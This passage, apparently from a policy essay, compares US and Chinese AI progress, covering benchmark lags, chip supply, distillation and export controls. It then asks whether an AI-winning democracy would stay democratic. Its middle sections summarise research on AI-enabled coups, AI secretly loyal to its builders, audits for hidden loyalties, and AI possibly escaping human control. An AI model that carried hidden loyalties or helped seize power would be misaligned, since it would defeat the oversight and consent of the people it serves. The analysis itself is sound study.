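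Two government bodies run their own tests. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May, CAISI (2026) put the model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2.

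Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two models on hacking alone. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

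| Chinese model | Tester | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Network attack | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Network attack | Almost 7 |

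One of these results falls outside UK AISI's range. On the network attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had never been at the frontier. UK AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them than of short tasks.

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the American leaders. On the same network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 security flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations,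 citing this assessment, puts Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking.

### Why the measures disagree

Reports that the gap is closing mostly compare scores. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured a 6 percent gap in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap effectively closed.

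If tests are too easy, a small difference in scores can hide a lead of many months. When CAISI tested models on graduate-level science questions, China's GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. An average of mostly older, easier tests will therefore show almost no gap. CAISI also keeps the programming test private, so developers can't train their models on its questions.

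Companies' own claims make the gap harder to measure. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on its private test, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. SPAR (2026), a research project, compared companies' scores with independent ones. It found that developers report scores about 5 percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also found that the size of the American lead varies nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

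A single index can give two estimates of how far one group of models trails another. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points. (This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States.) Epoch AI also reports that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. The estimates differ because scores jump when companies release new models. After a big American release, a rival may have matched the model that led four months earlier and still be 8 points behind the new one.

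The date of the comparison matters for the same reason. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released new models.

These figures don't measure how long China will take to catch up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A country that is seven months behind but improves at half the leader's speed would need 14 months to reach that level. Most published estimates are backward-looking, because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

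Unreleased models are the largest unknown. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which is a sensible guess. This correction may shrink in future. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories also seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. If they do, tests of downloadable models will understate what China has.

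### Who makes the chips and who uses them

Anthropic's figures for Huawei, 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, come from a comparison of the two companies' plans for future chips. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, published a comparison with the same percentages in December 2025. This kind of estimate multiplies the performance of each planned chip by the number the company can probably make. Huawei's percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's.

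The comparison covers only what two companies produce. Anthropic's other figure, an elevenfold American advantage, comes from a different study, which estimates how much compute each country can use. That figure applies only if the United States tightens its controls.

*China's AI runs on American chips*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the American advantage in making AI compute at about 50 to 1. Estimates of the American advantage in using compute are much lower. ChinaTalk and Astral Codex Ten report several of these estimates from the Institute for Progress.

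| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute each country makes | About 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |
| Compute from Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | 25 to 1 | Anthropic |
| Compute of the leading laboratories, including what they rent abroad | About 16 to 1 | ChinaTalk |
| Compute each country can use if the United States tightens its controls | About 11 to 1 | Anthropic |
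| Compute added in 2026, without smuggling | 31 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Compute added in 2026, with smuggling | 10 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Compute added in 2026, if the United States sells China advanced chips | About 2 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten |

(The last three are projections from 2025.)

Chinese companies run largely on American chips, so China uses far more compute than its own factories supply. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, which would give China three times what it would have from its own factories alone. At the Institute for Progress's rate of a little over three months per doubling of compute, losing the American chips would put China about five months further behind.

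China can't easily replace American AI chips. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have kept these from China since 2019. AI chips also need very fast memory, which American rules have barred from sale to China since December 2024. Only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips used Chinese-made memory in 2026. For the rest, the company relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

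Some American chips reach China legally. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to wait before buying it. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards during the year. Nvidia sells these cards for games and design, and they perform just under the limits in the export rules.

Smugglers bring other chips into China. One network replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement seems to have some effect. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. But some of that trade may have moved to other countries, or Chinese companies may have rented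 the same servers in Malaysia and Singapore instead of importing them.

Renting is the main way Chinese companies get access to advanced American chips. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home.

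In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on remote use that target this channel. Later that month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Training a model takes months, so any effect of the new rules will not appear until 2027.

### Learning from American models

If only compute mattered, China would be about 13 months behind, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. The institute thinks distillation cuts that gap by about half, a benefit that 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining six and a half months almost exactly match the gap that testers observe. But this calculation leaves out stolen secrets, cheaper training data and any difference in skill, so the close match is probably partly luck. The institute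 also had little evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments in distilling its R1 model.

Companies across the AI industry use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank that studies China. American laboratories object when rivals secretly distill their models. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that Anthropic had detected more than 16 million interactions of this kind with its models, through over 24,000 accounts, and had attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. She described this as a breach of the American companies' terms of service. Anthropic later accused Alibaba alone of exchanging more than 151 million messages with its models in three months. Both counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and decides for itself which customers look suspicious.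 But OpenAI and Google have reported similar attacks, and in September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of the same thing.

The White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on data taken from American laboratories, and on banned chips in Thailand. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor results at hacking fit the accusation about data. A model that copies another's answers might well do better on questions like those it has seen answered than on long attacks it must plan itself. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to American models at hacking than overall, so this explanation doesn't work for Chinese models in general.

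Copying American models through distillation has become harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to imitate. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that such defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. At OpenAI, testers trying to recover the hidden reasoning used to succeed in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent. But resellers still offer Chinese customers access through foreign accounts, and when a model edits files on a customer's computer, the customer can record every step even without the reasoning. If the defences hold and the Institute for Progress is right about distillation, the gap should widen noticeably within a year or so.

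Chinese companies can learn a good deal by following American ones closely, without breaking any rules. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch still doubts that laboratories with little compute can learn enough this way to keep up.

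### Talent, electricity, data and money

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, asks in an article for ChinaTalk why so many Americans believe China is winning when tests keep showing it months behind. She examines six reasons people commonly give. Talent, electricity and data are supposed to help China build better AI, while commercialisation, diffusion and the popularity of its open-weight models are supposed to help it gain more from the AI it has. She also asks whether each would matter if the United States slowed down temporarily.

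On talent, Qian argues that the often-cited researchers who have returned to China from the United States, such as Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, are exceptions. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and people of Chinese origin make up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, and they are short of chips, which limits how many ideas their researchers can try. But 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that more and more of them stay there to work. Both claims can be true, because the study of researchers who were already in the United States in 2019 leaves out graduates who stayed in China.

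China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that it generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. The per-person figure is not very relevant, since a data centre needs spare power in one place, regardless of the country's population. Her better argument is that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace chips and memory it doesn't have. Electricity would become a Chinese advantage if chips stopped being the scarcer input, as Aschenbrenner expected.

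Qian disagrees with Harari's idea that a surveillance state would have the best data for training AI. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, and companies such as Tencent, which owns WeChat, keep their content from outsiders, including other Chinese companies. Laboratories in both countries therefore start with much the same, mostly Western, text from the internet. Raw text is also becoming less important. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute used for training on raw text will fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026. The share for later training, which uses specialised tasks and examples, is projected to rise from 5 to 55 percent over the same period, and the Chinese industry that makes this material is still young.

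Qian doesn't include capital among her six reasons, probably because nobody thinks China is ahead there. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because most of them give their best models away. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Still, investors have bid up the Chinese company Z.ai, whose market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to about $65 billion by July, even though it had only $105 million in revenue in 2025.

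China's position in the world market is better than these revenues suggest, because its models are cheap. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Building the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. But it cost only $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, so Chinese models aren't the only cheap ones. One American start-up, Polsia, cut its monthly bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a Chinese model, and Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models. Anthropic says, however, that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones.

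Qian thinks people who fear a Chinese victory mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. She calls the fear more a matter of psychology than of capability. Her facts support this for the next year or two, the period she has in mind, but they don't show that China would still be behind in 2035, when it might make good chips of its own. A lead of about seven months is also less reassuring than she suggests if AI soon speeds up its own development. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese companies could use distillation to copy American models just as these become useful for AI research.

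### Is the American lead evidence for democracy?

Anthropic claims that China "would have had all the ingredients" to match or surpass American AI if its access to American compute had not been limited. If that is true, the American lead is partly a result of those limits and doesn't by itself show that American developers are better at building AI.

But the same paper says that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to compete, as well as the chips. Export controls explain at most part of the shortage of money, so lifting them would not have given the laboratories everything they needed.

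The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 percent. Companies that spend a quarter as much as their American rivals and pay 60 percent more for compute get less than a sixth as much of it. If each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, the higher price accounts for about two months of China's lag and the lower spending for about six and a half. On this estimate, most of the American advantage comes from higher spending rather than export controls.

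The Institute for Progress's projections suggest a much larger effect. If selling China advanced chips would have reduced the American advantage from 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1, then the controls account for more than seven months of lead, and the whole present gap is only about seven months. The two estimates differ mainly in how many chips Chinese companies would buy if they could. Beijing's reluctance to let them buy the H200 suggests that they would buy fewer than the institute assumed. But the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, and Beijing might be less strict about a better one. Better chips might also attract more investment, in which case the controls cause some of the shortage of money. The evidence doesn't settle whether the controls account for two months of the gap or seven.

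However, a government can only deny rivals what it or its allies control, and Anthropic rightly stresses that companies in democracies built the chip supply chain. That supply chain is better evidence for a structural advantage than the lead in models. The companies come from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so country size can't be the whole explanation. China had also spent heavily on its chip industry for years before the 2022 export controls without catching up.

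But these countries were not independent of one another. They traded freely within a US-led alliance and, until 1994, jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to communist states, so export restrictions helped shape the industry long before anyone worried about AI. South Korea and Taiwan entered the industry under authoritarian governments. An early start also helps in this industry. ASML needed about two decades to develop an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that chip factories could use, while China began its big push only in 2014. A democracy that started as late and as poor as China might be no further along.

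The alliance may be the most democratic part of this advantage. The Dutch government blocked ASML from selling its best machines to China at American urging, as Kroenig's theory that democracies make reliable allies would predict. But the United States also had leverage, because the machines contain American components. It's hard to tell how much the Dutch acted out of trust and how much under pressure.

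The United States is the only democracy that leads China in AI models. Anthropic calls China the only other country with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories chasing the frontier. If that is right, none of the other 86 countries that V-Dem classifies as democracies has such a laboratory, although many are richer per person than China and can buy Nvidia's chips freely. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.) If free institutions were the main reason for the American lead, Britain, Germany or Japan would probably be closer to the frontier than China is. Their absence from the frontier fits Gat's emphasis on size better than Kroenig's emphasis on democracy.

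## Whether a democracy that won would stay democratic

If a democracy won the competition for advanced AI, it would probably be the United States, so whether the winner stayed democratic would depend mostly on American institutions. AI could weaken those institutions. Governments of every kind have needed many people to carry out their orders, and AI could do much of that work instead.

### Rulers have needed people who could refuse

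In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The elected government fled, but ministry officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. The same kind of refusal had helped him earlier, when army commanders declined to fire on the troops marching into Berlin.

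South Korea was an established democracy when its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and enough legislators got inside to vote down the decree within hours.

Refusing orders works only if enough people do it. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other commanders.

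Rulers have also needed people's money. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to recall it because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. If a few data centres produced most of a country's income, its government could live off that income and worry much less about what ordinary taxpayers thought. If drones could patrol the streets and software could run the ministries, the government could also survive a strike like the one that defeated Kapp. It would only have to replace enough people to keep going without the rest. Von Knebel's argument that automation removes a reason for sharing power applies to any state, including one that was democratic when it won.

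AI could in principle be a stronger check on unlawful orders than people. Among a million soldiers, some will obey a criminal order and others will refuse. A million copies of one model will mostly behave alike, so nearly all will refuse if the model's makers have trained it to, but nearly all will obey if somebody removes that training. The power to refuse would therefore pass from the many people who carry out orders to the few who decide how to train the model.

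Oil states are the closest existing comparison. Saudi Arabia's government has long been funded mainly by oil rather than by taxes on its citizens. Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. That is encouraging for a country that has elections and courts before it has superintelligence. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if a government could do without them.

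### Is democracy a passing phase?

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, estimated that there was about an 80% chance that the spread of democracy would turn out to be temporary.

He starts by noting that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that nearly all of them were undemocratic until the last two centuries. Since democracy has been so rare, he argues, states may well return to that norm. One reader replied that people know enough about the causes of democracy to give this argument little weight, and that seems right. Whether those causes will last matters more than how recent democracy is. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, but nobody expects child mortality to return to that level just because low rates are recent.

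Garfinkel takes his account of those causes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their model, elites resist democracy because they fear what ordinary people would vote for. They resist less if that fear declines, or if they become more afraid of a revolt. Before industrialisation, the rich mostly owned land, which a government could divide among the farmers who already worked it. This gave poor people an obvious reason to demand land reform and landowners an obvious reason to stop them. The Roman tribune Gaius Gracchus, who championed land reform, died in 121 BC when his opponents in the Senate turned to force. In an industrial economy, more of a country's wealth comes from skills and machines. Seizing a factory may ruin it, and workers who earn decent wages have less reason to try, so elites have less to fear from elections.

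Automation could give the owners of AI more to fear from elections, because people who could no longer earn a living would have to demand that the state take a large share of the income from AI and give it to them. It could also give the owners less to fear from a revolt, because police and soldiers would be automated.

Earlier machines created new jobs to replace the old ones, which is an obvious objection to Garfinkel's argument. He replies that he assumes only that hiring people will eventually become unnecessary and more expensive than using machines. He doesn't need to assume that the amount of work is fixed, or that AI is already reducing the demand for labour.

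Another reader pointed out that nurses and plumbers may be harder for AI to replace than AI researchers. If so, AI might become far more capable than people, and perhaps escape their control, before it took most of their jobs. There might then be no period in which human elites ruled over people they didn't need. Garfinkel agreed that he should have stressed this more. But he thought people could keep governing themselves alongside far more capable AI systems, as long as most of those systems were tools rather than agents with their own aims.

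The same reader suggested that democracy might survive for a while out of habit, because political systems adapt slowly to new conditions. This is plausible, but an institution can survive out of habit after losing its power. The Roman Senate went on meeting for centuries after Augustus took control of the army and the most important provinces.

Garfinkel may also overestimate how much the owners of AI would fear redistribution. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the owners could give away a tenth of it, as much as the country produces now, and still be immensely rich. People might live very well on that, but they would have no way to make the owners keep giving it if the owners changed their minds.

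### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Garfinkel describes a slow decline. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster one in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that once AI is more broadly capable than people, a very small group or even one person could take over a state, including an established democracy. They identify three conditions that would raise the risk and propose safeguards against each.

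| Condition | Which check it weakens | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader replaces soldiers and officials | The leader no longer needs people to cooperate | Rules that government AI must follow the law, and several independent suppliers for critical systems |
| AI is secretly loyal to someone who helped to build it | Inspectors may approve a system that serves someone else | Audits for hidden loyalties and strong security inside laboratories |
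| A few people have sole access to the most powerful AI | Nobody else can see or counter what they do with it | Access for several parties and government oversight of laboratories |

Established democracies have had very few coups because a plotter would need help from many officers and officials, most of whom would refuse or reveal the plot. This protection disappears if AI replaces those people. An elected leader is well placed to replace them without breaking any law. Each step, such as replacing a unit of soldiers with drones, may save money and lives, and the rivalry with China is a reason to hurry.

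No coup of this kind has ever happened, so the case for expecting one rests on reasoning rather than precedent. That case may also underestimate how much people could do to prevent a coup before AI can replace them. While their cooperation is still needed, legislators could refuse to fund an automated army that answered to one person, and officers could warn the public about it. People would lose this power only by giving it up, though they might do so without noticing which step was the important one.

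The safeguards against misuse by a country's own leaders also make its models somewhat easier to steal, so the country will have to trade one risk against the other. The more people who can use a powerful model, the more opportunities spies have to steal it, and theft would shorten the lead that the entente strategy depends on. A single secret government project would be easier to protect from China, but it would also be the easiest for a president or a small group of officials to misuse.

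### Amodei's ranking of the dangers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, the political power they start with, and whether they have a history of repression. On the first two criteria, the American government ought to rank at least as high as China's, because it has better AI and more power. He ranks it second, behind the Chinese Communist Party, because it has a better record and its laws normally keep the army and spies from acting against citizens. The ranking therefore depends on those laws continuing to work, and Amodei says that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

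He worries about four uses of AI: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He thinks democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He accepts that they may need autonomous weapons and strategic advice for defence, but he fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run an army of drones by themselves. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly.

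American law may not prevent the surveillance Amodei fears. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but he doubts that it would stop the government from recording conversations in public places. That gap mattered less when nobody could listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate each citizen's loyalty. He would support a new law against such surveillance, or even a constitutional amendment.

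Companies come last of the four because they lack a state's legitimacy, police and army, but he thinks they could use their products to manipulate millions of users. He suggests that they publicly promise not to build up military hardware in private or let one person use huge amounts of compute without accountability. Such a promise would do little to restrain someone who already had that much power. And if a company's AI came to do most of a government's work, the gap between the company and a state would be much smaller than it is now.

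### How democratic the United States is now

Most of the recent fall in the American score on V-Dem's index came in a single year. Nord and colleagues call that year's drop the largest in their American data, which begin in 1789. They calculate that a similar decline took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about a decade in Turkey.

The largest change was in Congress. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while the measure for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders, and Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to investigate illegal conduct by the executive. This makes Amodei's hope that other branches would oversee military AI look optimistic.

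Freedom House, a Washington organisation, reports a much smaller decline. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still rates it "Free". Freedom House says none of the 88 countries in that category lost more points during the year. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports that this is the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, and the same as South Africa's.

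| | V-Dem | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 |
| Score for 2024 | 0.75 | 84 |
| Score for 2025 | 0.57 | 81 |
| Category | Electoral democracy | Free |
| Treatment of elections | Carries over its ratings of the 2024 elections | Full marks for the presidential and congressional elections |

The two organisations disagree partly because they combine their ratings differently. Freedom House's analysts award up to four points on each of 25 questions and add them up, so a country with a weak Congress loses only a few points. V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine many experts' answers, and about half of its final score comes from multiplying an electoral component by a liberal one, so weak checks on the president also reduce the credit a country gets for good elections. V-Dem's approach seems better suited to the question about AI, since elections would do little to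 restrain a president who had an automated army and faced no checks between elections.

The political scientists Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Daniel Ziblatt go further than either organisation. In their Foreign Affairs article "The Price of American Authoritarianism", they argue that the United States became a *competitive authoritarian* state in 2025. In such a state the opposition can run and sometimes win, but the government misuses its power to punish critics and make the contest unfair. They cite the use of prosecutors and regulators against opponents, universities and the media. They think the change is reversible, largely because the opposition can still win elections.

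Other scholars disagree. James Campbell, a retired political scientist at the University at Buffalo, told NPR in 2025 that Trump was using legitimate presidential powers to deal with long-standing problems. A more technical objection comes from "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024), in which Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a worldwide decline in countable measures, such as how often governments lose elections. They suggested that experts may have become gloomier because of news coverage. This is a reason to distrust small changes in expert scores, but the American change is large, and some of the evidence doesn't depend on how pessimistic experts are. For example, Freedom House reports that the administration withheld money Congress had voted for and spent other money without its approval.

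Whether the United States is still a democracy depends partly on where one draws the line, and on elections that neither organisation has scored yet. Nord and colleagues call the November 2026 midterms decisive, because V-Dem updates its ratings of elections only in years when a country holds them. For AI, the label matters less than the trend, which is that the president's power over the rest of the government has grown quickly just as the most powerful AI systems are arriving.

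### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested who decides how the U.S. government uses AI. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used its model Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

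The Pentagon argued that it had no plans for illegal surveillance, that its rules already covered autonomous weapons, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets on its own, and that the law had not kept up with what AI could do with information about citizens. Government agencies can already buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and AI could assemble it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

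In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei a few days to agree. He threatened to name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let foreign enemies sabotage American systems. He also threatened to force the company to cooperate under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said the contract respected similar limits. After criticism, it added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

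Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the measures because she thought the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, which was based on a different law. While the cases continued, Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

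The Pentagon had a point, though it is easy to see the company as defending citizens against their government. Amodei, unlike Trump, had not been elected. If a laboratory's managers could decide which military operations were acceptable, elections would matter less, and the next managers might have worse judgement. But an elected government is accountable only if the law limits what it can do. Congress had passed no law that settled either question, so a cabinet secretary and a chief executive were negotiating rules that the legislature should have set.

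The judges didn't settle those questions either. Lin considered whether the government could punish a company for its views, not whether the army could use AI for surveillance. Anthropic lost business by refusing, but the Pentagon could still get advanced AI from another company that was willing to supply it.

Employees had some influence. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and their employers had reason to listen because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. This dependence on workers is an old check on power, and it will weaken as AI takes over more of the research.

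### Reasons to expect democracy to survive

Rich democracies have a very good record of staying democratic. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) argues from a century of evidence that wealth and competition between parties usually protect democracy, and that democracies that backslid have survived more often than they have broken down. Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimated that the risk of breakdown in the United States was extremely low, and far lower than it had been in any democracy that failed.

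Both studies were written before Trump's second term, but a few bad years don't outweigh a century of evidence. A more serious problem is that the countries in these studies got rich through economies that needed educated workers. If that is why wealth protects democracy, a country whose wealth came from machines might lose the protection as it got richer. A low yearly risk can also add up, which matters if the victory is meant to be permanent. A democracy with a 0.1 percent risk of ending each year has a 95 percent chance of lasting 50 years, but at 1 percent a year the chance falls to about 60 percent.

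American courts still restrain the president. Judges blocked many of Trump's orders in 2025, including one that would have required voters to prove their citizenship and given Washington more control over how states count votes. But according to Freedom House, the administration often persuaded the Supreme Court to let disputed measures continue while the cases went on. Courts also have no army. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a court order that let black pupils attend a white school. Judges depend on people who will carry out their rulings even when a president doesn't want them to. If AI replaced those people, it would have to obey the courts for judges to keep restraining presidents. This is one reason Davidson and his co-authors want government AI systems to follow the law rather than a person.

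Federalism may be a stronger protection. The states run American elections, so no president could take over vote counting by replacing a few officials in Washington. Democrats held 24 of the 50 governorships at the end of 2025. Some Republican state politicians have also defied Trump. In December 2025 Indiana's Republican-controlled senate rejected a new congressional map he had demanded. But states have used the same freedom to tilt elections. Freedom House reports that Texas, Missouri and North Carolina redrew their maps to gain about seven seats for the Republicans, and that California responded with a map meant to gain five for the Democrats.

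Elections can reverse a democratic decline that is already under way. Nord and colleagues list ten countries that are now recovering from one, and in five of them, including Poland and Brazil, the recovery began before democracy had broken down. Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party in 2023 after eight years in government. But Poland's score is still below its 2015 level, and Zambia, which recovered after an election in 2021, has since declined again. The governments responsible for these declines also still needed many people to carry out their orders. A government with powerful AI could watch its opponents far more closely, and *AI-tocracy* suggests that such surveillance can make protest less effective.

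If several AI companies have equally good models, none of them can easily use its own to take over the country. But if one company refuses a government's request, the government can go to another. Having several companies therefore protects better against a coup by a company than against misuse by a president, unless the same legal limits apply to all of them.

AI could also make democratic institutions work better. In an experiment published in Science in 2024, researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler at Google DeepMind asked small groups in Britain about divisive political questions. An AI system drafted statements that each group might agree on, and participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56 percent of the time. That is a modest advantage, but an AI system could mediate for thousands of groups at once. AI could also help a small congressional staff search millions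 of government records for signs of abuse, but only if the executive handed over the records and members of Congress wanted to know what was in them.

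## How the expectation shapes forecasts of who will control advanced AI

Anyone forecasting the arrival of advanced AI has to decide who builds it, how far behind the others are, who in the winning country controls it, and what happens afterwards. The expectation that democracies will win can influence each of these choices, often without any argument. For instance, American models lead in both of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, by different margins.

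*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known forecast of this kind. It tells a month-by-month story with two endings. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team drew on trends in AI, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out how governments and companies might act. They aimed to predict events accurately and don't recommend either ending.

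### The competitors in *AI 2027*

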